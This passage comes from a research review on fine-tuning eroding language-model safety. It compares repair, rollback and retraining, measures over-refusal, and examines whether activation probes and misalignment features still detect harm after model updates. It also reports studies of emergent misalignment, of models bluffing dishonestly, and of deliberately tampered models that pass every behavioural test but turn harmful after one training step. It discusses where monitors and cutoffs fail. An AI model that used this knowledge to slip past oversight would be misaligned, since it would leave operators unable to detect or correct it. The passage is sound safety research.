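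This success is weaker evidence of latent safety than it first appears, because the add-on had already learned to refuse from 5,000 harmful requests and may bring safety into the eroded model from outside. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch that seems to do this. Fine-tuning had lowered the safety scores of eight versions of Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 4.9 points, and the patch raised them by 8.5, more than they had lost. If safety is this easy to add, an operator can repair a model quickly whether or not its original safety survived.

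### Repair, rollback and retraining

An operator who finds that a model has eroded doesn't have to repair it. One alternative is rollback, which means returning to the model as it was before fine-tuning. Another is to start from that model and repeat the fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in. Latent safety is worth only what it saves compared with the cheapest of these options:

saving = min(V, Cₘ, Cₛ) − Cᵣ

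- V is the value of the new task ability, which rollback would give up.
- Cₘ is the cost of repeating the fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in.
- Cₛ is the cost of teaching safety to the fine-tuned model from the start.
- Cᵣ is the cost of a repair that draws on latent safety.

Suppose the task ability is worth $50,000, repeating the fine-tuning costs $2,000, teaching safety from the start costs $20,000 and the repair costs $10. Latent safety then saves $1,990, because repeating the fine-tuning is the cheapest alternative to the repair. Comparing the repair only with teaching safety from the start would give a saving of $19,990, which is about ten times too high. If the task ability were worth only $500, the cheapest alternative would be rollback, which loses that ability, and latent safety would save $490.

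Zhang and colleagues tested versions of all three options on the same model, Llama-2 7B Chat, after fine-tuning it on harmless SQL data. For the retraining option, they tried several published methods, including Lisa, which adds safety data to the fine-tuning, and STAR-DSS, which uses a safety signal for each token to decide what the model should learn.

| Option | ASR | SQL score | Extra GPU time | Extra data |
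|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fine-tuned model | 15.4% | 99.4 | None | None |
| Rollback | 0.0% | 14.9 | None | None |
| Retraining with Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 hours | A large safety dataset |
| Retraining with STAR-DSS | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 hours | Additional datasets |
| One-example repair | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 hours | One example |

The times for the two retraining methods are the extra time each adds to ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who discovers the erosion afterward would also have to repeat the fine-tuning.

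Repair does best in this comparison, but rollback would often do better than it does here, because the original model scored only 14.9 on SQL. The score counts the words that a query shares with a reference answer, so it may be low partly because the original model formats its answers differently. A repair can save less when the original model is already good at the task. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5 before fine-tuning on the same data and 100.0 afterward, so rolling it back would have lost only 2.5 points.

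Rollback is clearly better than repair when fine-tuning has damaged a model's general abilities. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 5,000 everyday instructions, and its score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.5% to 30.6%. Repairing it with 50 examples restored its refusals but raised the score only to 32.7%, leaving a safe model that knew far less than the original. When they fine-tuned with LoRA instead, the model scored 64.5% before the repair and 65.6% after it, so it was more worth repairing.

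An operator who saves copies of a model during fine-tuning can also roll back to an intermediate copy. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that became broadly misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code. Stopping at step 8 preserved their performance on the coding task and avoided the misalignment. Rolling back needs no safety data, but it only works if the model learns the task before its safety erodes.

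Retraining takes longer than repair, and its results vary. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that safety survives when synthetic safety examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, but *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing in random safety examples gave very inconsistent results. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models trained on well-behaved answers to research questions behaved badly in situations that called for privacy. Adding general safety examples did not reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the original training data four to one. An operator who no longer has the fine-tuning data also cannot retrain.

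The time that repair saves matters most to companies that host many models. Li and colleagues measured the extra computing time each method needs per model on Llama 3.1 8B. A method that protects safety during fine-tuning took 2,343 seconds and the one-example repair took 15. Their own add-on took 0.4 seconds, after a one-time preparation of about 21 minutes. The one-example repair therefore saves about 39 minutes per model compared with protection during fine-tuning, which is trivial for a business with one model but reduces computing time from about 6,500 hours to 42 for a provider with 10,000 customer models.

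Repair can also damage the task ability it is meant to preserve. In tests by Li and colleagues, the one-example repair cut SQL accuracy from 81% to 19% in a Llama model that had been fine-tuned only on harmless data. It changed scores on the other tasks very little. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested longer repairs, one of which lowered a Llama model's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. An operator therefore has to test the repaired model on its task as well as on harmful requests, which may take longer than the repair.

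Safety can also be restored without changing the model's weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) uses measurements of a fine-tuned model's activations to generate a small safety network that runs beside it. This network triggers a refusal for harmful requests and lets the fine-tuned model answer the rest. The share of harmful replies fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. Where such a filter is available, the model's own refusals don't need to be restored, which further reduces the benefit of latent safety.

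### Repair outside the laboratory

The evidence comes mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-2 70B and GPT-4.1 are larger, but neither is close to the strongest current models. The proof about training steps does not establish that the low-rank pattern holds in those stronger models.

Nearly all the tests also measure refusals of plainly harmful requests, and a model can pass them while other parts of its safety remain damaged. Li and colleagues did not test borderline requests, where a repaired model might refuse too much or too little. The results also may not carry over to emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reversed emergent misalignment with a small number of correct answers, but warns that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misbehavior. Rao and colleagues found that differences in answer length explained much of one such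 rapid recovery.

The researchers in these experiments also had an advantage that many operators lack. They knew that the model's safety had eroded, usually because they had caused it, and they had the original model for comparison.

A provider could avoid relying on such knowledge by repairing every fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues designed their add-on for this use, and it needs no access to the customer's data. Repairs made for other reasons might also restore safety. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a method for recovering general abilities lost during fine-tuning by removing what it treats as random noise left in the model. The method tended to preserve or recover safety too, although the researchers used no safety data to set its strength. An operator who noticed only a drop in quality and applied the method might therefore also restore some refusals.

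Routine repair would be applied to many models that had lost little or no safety, so any damage to their task performance would bring almost no benefit. The Llama model that lost most of its SQL accuracy was such a model, fine-tuned on harmless data for an ordinary business task. A provider would need a repair that reliably preserves the task performance of such models before applying it to every model.

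## What a repair leaves unrestored

Even if a repaired model again refuses plainly worded harmful requests, it may still be less safe than it was originally. It may comply when someone words a harmful request to get around its refusals, or when a harmful request falls within its specialty, such as medicine. It may also be dishonest or careless in tasks that don't call for refusal.

### Plain harmful requests

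Repairs do best on plain requests. The one-example repair by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, brought every model in their main experiment back to its original attack success rate (ASR) or below. But a repair that works well on one set of plain requests can work less well on another. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models that gave more harmful answers than ordinary chat models. One change to the prompt cut the larger model's harmful replies from 29% to 1% on the AdvBench request set, but only from 33% to 17% on JailbreakBench. The change also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 88% to 77%.

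### Adversarial requests

A test of plain requests can also miss damage completely. The best example comes from SPECTRA, a repair for models fine-tuned in a specialty, which *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* introduced. SPECTRA involves no further training. It takes the original model's refusal direction r, which separates the model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, and writes it into a weight matrix W of the fine-tuned model:

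W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW.

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests. Where the old matrix would output h, the new one outputs

h + α (rᵀΠh) r.

The edit therefore amplifies a refusal signal already present in h. A harmless request should produce little of that signal, so the edit should barely affect it.

The researchers tried SPECTRA on five fine-tuned models. The table shows each model's attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair on 100 plain requests, under one automated adversarial attack, and on harmful requests from the model's specialty.

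| Model and specialty | Plain requests | Adversarial attack | Requests in the specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The medical version of Llama 2 already refused every plain request, so that test showed no need for repair. But the attack still succeeded 31% of the time. A simpler version of SPECTRA, without Π, cut this to 4%, and the final version cut it to 6%.

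A test that uses plain requests can miss such damage because it records only whether the model refuses, not how far its refusal signal is above the level needed to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5. The original model's signal is 10, and fine-tuning lowers it to 7. Both models refuse every plain request, but an attack that lowers the signal by 3 succeeds only against the fine-tuned one.

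Measurements inside the medical model fit this explanation. Fine-tuning had brought its activations on harmful and harmless requests closer together, and the layer that SPECTRA edits contributed about a quarter less to the refusal signal. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers, which passed on a weaker signal, rather than from the layer's own weights. SPECTRA compensates for the weaker signal at a later layer but does not repair the earlier ones, so any other behavior that depends on them may remain impaired.

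The researchers did not report how often the attack succeeds against the original Llama 2, so some of the 31% success rate may predate the medical training. The repair made the model harder to attack, but it is unclear whether the model became as hard to attack as the original. After the repair, the attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time against the law and finance versions of Llama 2. The method may also work only for some kinds of erosion. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that restoring the refusal direction had essentially no effect on models fine-tuned on harmful examples.

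### Harmful requests within the specialty

Fine-tuning for a specialty can leave a model less safe in that specialty than elsewhere. The medical version of Llama 2 complied with none of the plain harmful requests but with 28.8% of the harmful medical ones. SPECTRA lowered this to 11.6% without medical safety data, which suggests that some of the missing safety was not specific to medicine and could be transferred from the original model. The remaining failures are hard to interpret because, here too, the researchers did not report the original model's compliance rate.

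The difference may arise because the new expertise outweighs the refusals. Li, Si and colleagues identified the parts of their reasoning models that mattered most for reasoning but not for safety. Removing those parts made the models safer, while removing a random 20% of the network did not. If medical training works the same way, harmful medical questions would activate the new expertise most strongly, and refusals of those questions would be the hardest for a repair to restore. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

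The original model may also never have learned to respond well to harmful requests from specialists, which can look like ordinary work. *TRIDENT* (2025), a set of safety tests for finance, medicine and law, found that legal models often treated unethical requests as questions from a client and suggested workarounds. Several specialized law and finance models had the lowest safety scores. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested many systems on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and concluded that a model's general safety does not show how safe it is in medicine.

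A repair cannot restore a kind of safety that the original model lacked, so the developer has to teach it. *PolicyAlign* (2026) suggests that this is feasible. In its experiment, training Qwen2.5 7B on written safety policies for medicine, law and finance improved the model's safety in all three fields and largely preserved its usefulness. The experiment did not involve an eroded model, so it does not show whether earlier safety training would have made the policies quicker to learn.

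A specialized model might remain more dangerous than the original even if its refusal rate fully recovers. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found that medical fine-tuning may make harmful answers easier to act on, a change that the attack success rate does not measure.

### Honesty, advice and careful action

Refusal does not help when the user asks for something harmless and the model gives a dishonest or dangerous answer. Dubiński and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether repair fixes such behavior. They made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 ordinary conversations. The repaired model did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It still misbehaved when prompts resembled the coding data, but on only two of the eight test questions.

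Mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful training data left far more hidden damage. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answer as a Python string. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different amounts of each kind of data. It still suggests that an operator who repeats the fine-tuning with good examples mixed in should not trust a clean result on standard questions.

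*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate can conceal a large shift in a single behavior. A repaired model might therefore score well on average and still flatter users or give bad medical advice more often than the original did. Filters can also miss such behavior. *HyperSafe*, for example, checks only whether the user's request is harmful, so it would let through a bad answer to a harmless question.

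Some evidence shows that repair can restore refusals in AI agents, which act by calling software tools. Hahm, Min and colleagues found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) that training models on agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks. Adding automatically generated phrases to the start of the agents' replies made the agents refuse more harmful web browsing and coding tasks, and they still did well on harmless ones.

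Refusals in chat may not carry over to an agent's actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available in finance, healthcare, education or law. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for instance, it requested protected data or skipped a required approval. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3 14B had one of the highest refusal rates in chat, at 75%, and the largest gap between its chat refusals and its tool calls.

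The researchers also tried an intervention much like a repair, though these models had not gone through erosion or repair. In most of the models, the refusal signal was weaker when tools were available, so the researchers raised it to its level in the chat version of the request. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. Signals strong enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also stopped harmless tool use or made the output worse. A repair that strengthens the refusal direction may therefore restore good behavior in chat but do much less when the same model acts as an agent.

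An agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request, for example by deleting files it should have kept. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studied this with 144 simulated tasks, scoring safety and helpfulness separately. The researchers expected later helpfulness training to sharply reduce safety, as it often does in chat, but found that safety training may persist. If careful action erodes less than refusal does, there may be less to repair. No one seems to have published a test of whether an agent that became careless after fine-tuning is careful again once a repair has restored its refusals.

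### When little is left to recover

Everything so far assumes that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some degree. That may not hold for guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none after it. All its replies were then off-topic or incoherent, so it didn't comply with the prompts either.

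The researchers also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In the last layer, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. Similarity to the original arrangement of activations fell from 1 to 0, where 1 means the arrangement is unchanged.

Such a collapse would rule out repairs that amplify a surviving signal. SPECTRA adds α(rᵀΠh) r to a layer's output, so if h is the same for harmful and harmless requests, the addition is the same too. The model would then either become more likely to refuse every request or stay as it was. A developer would have to teach the model the distinction again, which might take as many resources as training a new guard model from the same starting point.

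It is uncertain whether the model had really lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. The measurements come from the last layer, and earlier layers may still have separated the two, in which case a small correction near the output might be enough. The incoherent replies suggest that fine-tuning damaged the model generally, not just its safety. The behavioral test was also small and badly suited to guard models. It searched the replies to 20 harmful prompts for words of refusal or compliance, and it could not classify 90% of the replies from another guard model, LlamaGuard, even before that model was fine-tuned.

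The other two models did not collapse. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from 5% to 15% on the keyword test, although its activations on harmful and harmless prompts moved somewhat closer together. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%, and its attack success rate on a larger set of tests rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. But by one measure, its internal separation of harmful from harmless prompts improved slightly. WildGuard's problem may therefore lie in how it uses that separation, which would make repair more promising.

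Hossain and colleagues report that Granite Guardian "recovers" a refusal rate of 75%, but they achieved this by fine-tuning the original model again with a penalty for changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. They did not try to repair any of the damaged models, so the result shows that the collapse was largely preventable, but not how hard it would be to reverse. An operator who still has the original guard model and the fine-tuning data could use the same penalty and would not need latent safety.

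### Whether safety has its own part of the weights

How much a targeted repair can restore depends partly on whether safety occupies a distinct part of the model's weights. The low-rank safety gradient that Zhang and colleagues found suggests a small, well-defined correction can bring refusals back. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, however, argues that safety is mixed up with the model's general learning.

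The study used five Llama and Qwen models. To look for the part of the weights responsible for safety, the researchers subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the directions in which the two differed most as candidates. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. The candidate directions contained about the same share of the weight changes from both kinds of fine-tuning. They improved mathematics and increased harmfulness more than random directions did, so they seemed to be directions in which any training has a strong effect.

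In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the candidate directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen more if those directions had been specific to safety.

The researchers also considered whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. They took the main directions of two weight changes, wrote them as the columns of matrices A and B, and calculated

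overlap = (the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB) ÷ (the number of columns in the smaller matrix).

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if one set lies entirely within the other. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with mathematics training than with safety training, although one might expect it to reverse the changes from safety training. When the same measure was applied to activations, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems.

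The evidence about activations is weaker than the evidence about weights. Two groups of points on a sheet of paper can spread in the same directions and still be separated by a straight line, if one group is on the left and the other is on the right. High overlap in directions is therefore compatible with a refusal direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and SPECTRA's results suggest that such a direction exists.

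SPECTRA does not settle the dispute over weights, though, because the projection Π keeps between half and three quarters of the available dimensions, too many to show that safety sits in a small region. The edit also had some side effects. In the finance version of Gemma 2, whose safety improved the most, the score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 91% to 86%.

If safety has its own part of the weights, a developer can correct that part and expect little change elsewhere. Comparing the corrected part with the same part of the original model would also show whether the repair was complete. If safety is entangled with general learning, a correction large enough to restore it will probably affect other abilities, and the developer will have to test the model's behavior widely to judge the repair. Retraining from the original model would then look better than a targeted repair.

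A targeted repair could restore a model's refusals without repairing the rest of the damage to its safe behavior. Refusing an obviously harmful request is a simple response, and several methods can restore it with small changes. Honesty and careful judgment depend on much of what the model knows, so they are less likely to have a separate part of the weights that a repair could target.

### Refusals of harmless requests

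A repair can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, and the ASR does not detect this. The SPECTRA researchers measured over-refusal by sending 1,000 harmless instructions to the five specialized models before and after repair. SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while five other methods raised it by averages of 7.5 to 94 points. The method with the largest increase adds the refusal direction to the model's activations without checking whether the request is harmful, so the repaired models refused almost everything. The researchers ran these five methods for comparison with their own, so they may not have found the best settings for them.

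Ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal, because few of them look dangerous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two harder tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, which use harmless prompts with risky-sounding language, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Over-refusal can be severe even without such prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that Deep Alignment, which trains a model for stronger safety, often made it reject more than 10% of harmless questions on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Their own method, Any-Depth Alignment, reads the model's internal harm signal without retraining the model, and it caused almost no over-refusal on those tests or on XSTest.

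False refusals matter most in specialties where legitimate questions sound dangerous. A nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is fatal, and a bank's compliance officer may need to know how people launder money. SPECTRA's test of false refusals used general instructions, so it does not show how the repaired medical and finance models would respond to such questions.

Because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, even a small rise in the rate of false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) can affect many users. Suppose a medical assistant built on Gemma 2 receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 20 are harmful. At the rates the researchers measured, SPECTRA would prevent about three harmful answers a day and add about 30 false refusals. SafeMERGE, a rival method, raised the false refusal rate in the same model by 11.2 points, which would add about 1,100 a day. If that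 many refusals led to complaints, an operator might weaken or remove the repair, and the harmful answers would return.

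## Whether latent safety helps to detect erosion

In the earlier example of exposure time, faster detection prevented more harm than faster repair. Latent safety might help with detection too. If an eroded model still represents a request as harmful while answering it, software that reads the model's activations could flag the request. The software could also track how often the model answers such requests, and a rise would suggest erosion.

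The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score something, such as how harmful a request is. A developer trains the probe on labeled requests and chooses a cutoff score above which it flags a request. This works only if the activations still encode harmfulness after fine-tuning and a probe trained on the original model can read it in the fine-tuned one. False alarms must also be few enough to handle, and whoever monitors the model needs access to its activations.

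### Survival of the harm signal

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on six safety-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples until it refused almost nothing, and applied the old probes unchanged. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 72 measurements, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995.

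The harm signal therefore survived, but safety training may have contributed little to it. Three of the underlying pretrained models separated the same requests almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the surviving separation comes from pretraining. A developer could probably use such a probe even if fine-tuning had removed all the effects of safety training, so the probe's usefulness is not a benefit of latent safety.

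A model can also keep recognizing problems whose answers it cannot derive after it stops being honest about them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that learned to bluff on such problems through reinforcement learning. A probe trained beforehand to distinguish derivable from underivable problems still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in ten runs that ended in bluffing. But its scores had shifted. After training, the underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, although a score above zero was supposed to mean "derivable".

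### Reusing an old probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models through 12 kinds of update. Storing the weights at lower precision had little effect. After fine-tuning, however, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method, and in 13.75% of cases it fell below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable probe. Probes for harmful requests lost at least 0.05 in 36% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes trained to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

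In most of these cases, the signal had moved rather than disappeared. Training a new probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a conversion from the new activations to the old form, and applies the old probe to the result. This worked for all 111 probes that needed repair, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

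A high AUROC after a model update does not guarantee that the old cutoff still works. If the update raises every score by the same amount, harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, but more harmless requests cross the cutoff. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless requests and then ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The table shows the two extremes.

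| Update | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained to chat version | 0.917 → 0.911 | 40% → 79% | 1.01% → 15.12% |
| Mistral 7B chat version, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 74% → 37% | about 1% → under 0.1% |

In the second case, the probe lost half of its ability to catch harmful requests while its AUROC barely changed. The old cutoffs also failed on the eroded models that Lee and colleagues tested, sorting at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of the 72 measurements.

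A developer can reset the cutoff by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the score that again flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this in nine tests, and the false alarm rate returned to about 1% in all of them. On eroded models, a similar reset by Lee and colleagues gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so resetting the cutoff may not be enough after severe erosion. The developer also has to know that the model has changed, and a developer who knows this could run a refusal test instead.

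### False alarms

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 20 are harmful, and uses the first probe in the table. Before the update, the probe flags about 8 harmful requests and 101 harmless ones each day, so 7% of its flags are correct. After the update, it flags about 16 harmful requests and 1,509 harmless ones, so only 1% are correct.

Counting the flagged requests that the model answers would reveal erosion only slowly. Suppose the probe keeps its original accuracy, but erosion raises the model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 75%. Of the 8 harmful requests flagged each day, the model now answers 6 instead of almost none. If it answers all 101 harmless ones both before and after erosion, the daily count rises from about 101 to 107. A count of that size varies by about 10 from day to day by chance, so the developer would need almost two weeks of data to notice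 the rise. An increase in the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 1.07% would raise the count by the same amount.

False alarms are also more common where legitimate questions sound dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four pretrained models and reused them on chat and reasoning models built from those models. On the main test set, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. At their default cutoff on the pretrained models, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless requests. A probe on a medical or computer security assistant could therefore produce far more false alarms than a test on general requests would suggest.

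### Internal signals compared with refusals

A probe may also track whether the model is about to refuse, rather than whether the request is harmful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, express this as

score = a J + b P + noise,

where J is a judgment of the request and P reflects the model's tendency to refuse it. If b P dominates, the score falls as refusals erode, so the probe fails just when the developer needs it.

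To tell the two apart, they took the prompts that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse, and calculated

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

π(A) is the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts that A refused from those that A answered, and π(B) is the same for B. If both scores depend only on the prompt, in the same way, they rank the prompts identically. Since A refused exactly the prompts that B answered, π(B) is then 1 − π(A), and Π is 0. Scores that follow each model's own refusals give a positive Π. For comparison, the models' own probability of starting a reply with a refusal phrase gave 0.45 to 0.49.

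Mishra and colleagues tested 38 probes and similar tools on 15 chat models, using requests they had reworded or framed persuasively. They set each tool's cutoff so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. Readings taken just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. But that advantage followed the models' refusal decisions, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' keyword search had missed.

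Readings taken at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of refusal, as monitoring an eroded model requires. But they caught fewer harmful requests than the models refused, and they did no better than classifiers given only the text. A text classifier works without access to the model, and its cutoff doesn't shift when someone fine-tunes the model.

These models' safety training had not eroded, so the evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues got better results with probes, which beat a classifier based on word counts in 67 of 72 measurements on damaged models. But they tested the probes on the same prompts they had used for training, which gave the probes an advantage. When Tsatsos moved from the main test set to prompts from other sources, the probes' AUROC lead over a text classifier went from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20.

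A probe needs the model's activations, which a business that uses the model through the provider's service usually cannot read. A company that hosts the model can read them with almost no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. A business without access to activations may still be able to ask the model whether a request is unsafe, since the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested labeled nearly all harmful requests unsafe even though they complied with most of them.

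### Features that signal misbehavior

A developer can also look for internal signs of misbehavior instead of surviving signs of safety. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large set. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of the pretrained version of GPT-4o, with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active at a time.

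They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most on 44 test prompts. To find out which ones affected behavior, they added each feature to the original model's activations and checked whether the model began to misbehave. They also subtracted features from the misaligned models to see whether misbehavior fell. Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most important was one they called the "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining data.

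A rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of experiments. Activations on a single prompt were often enough to distinguish them. The feature rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas the main behavioral test first detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test but was more deceptive on other tests.

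The researchers had an easier task than most developers would. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, had prompts that triggered it, and could compare the model before and after brief fine-tuning. They partly removed the first two advantages by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, so someone inspecting the top 100 could have found it. But its activation did not rise much in models that gave misaligned and often incoherent answers after training on text written by people, so a monitor based on it would have missed those models.

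*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) offers some evidence that such signs carry over between models. Its harmful-behavior probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.95 on the models they were trained on, and did better than chance in all 30 pairings with other models.

The toxic persona feature offers a promising way to detect emergent misalignment, but this does not depend on latent safety. The feature comes from pretraining and signals misbehavior. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on the same bad data.

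### What remained after realignment

The OpenAI researchers also tested how quickly training on good data could reverse the damage from insecure code. After 35 training steps on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of answers still counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some misbehavior had not returned to its normal level after 180 steps.

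After realignment on health advice, the toxic persona feature's activation fell but did not return to its original level. This model also wrote insecure code more often than the one realigned on secure code. The remaining activation may therefore be a sign of damage that the main test no longer detects.

A developer could use this to decide when to stop a repair, continuing until the model passes its tests and the feature returns to its original level. The developer could also use the feature to choose which repaired models need wider testing, for instance with prompts that resemble the bad training data. The feature might also predict which models will relapse most easily, although the researchers did not test this. All these uses require a record of the feature's level before the damage. The evidence for the residue comes from a narrow set of experiments on one model, so a developer should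 treat a residue as a reason to test further rather than as proof that a repair failed.

### Misalignment after one training step

Internal tests might also reveal dangers that no behavioral test can find. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can pass every behavioral test and still become misaligned after one training step on harmless data.

They define a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is a request and y is an answer the model must not give. A model f passes if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. It is robust to a dataset V if it still passes after one training step of any size α,

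θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where θ stands for the parameters and L for the training error. The theorem applies to any nonempty O and V, under mild technical conditions. It shows that passing does not imply robustness, and that no test based only on inputs and outputs can establish robustness, even with unlimited queries.

The proof relies on the fact that different parameters can produce identical outputs. If part of a network computes W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A, but changes how the network responds to training. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply to 1, but the effect of a small training step on the output is proportional to the sum of the two numbers' squares, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. With enough spare parameters, one can choose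 A so that a single training step makes the network produce a particular forbidden answer.

The researchers also built fragile models in practice. They trained the models to behave well before any further training, but badly after one simulated training step on 32 harmless instructions. They trained for refusals and honesty separately. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Model and update | Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct trivia answers |
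|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before the step | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary model, after the step | 97.3% | 58.2% |
| Fragile model, before the step | 95.4% | 54.9% |
| Fragile model, after the step | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Fragile model, after one step on math problems instead | 92.3% | 54.9% |

The effect mostly disappeared when the step used math problems, and the researchers could not produce it with a step one-tenth the size. They do not claim that ordinary training creates such models, so the result is mainly a warning about models that have been deliberately tampered with. The fragile models also were not built exactly as in the proof, so a broad enough behavioral test might have distinguished them from ordinary ones.

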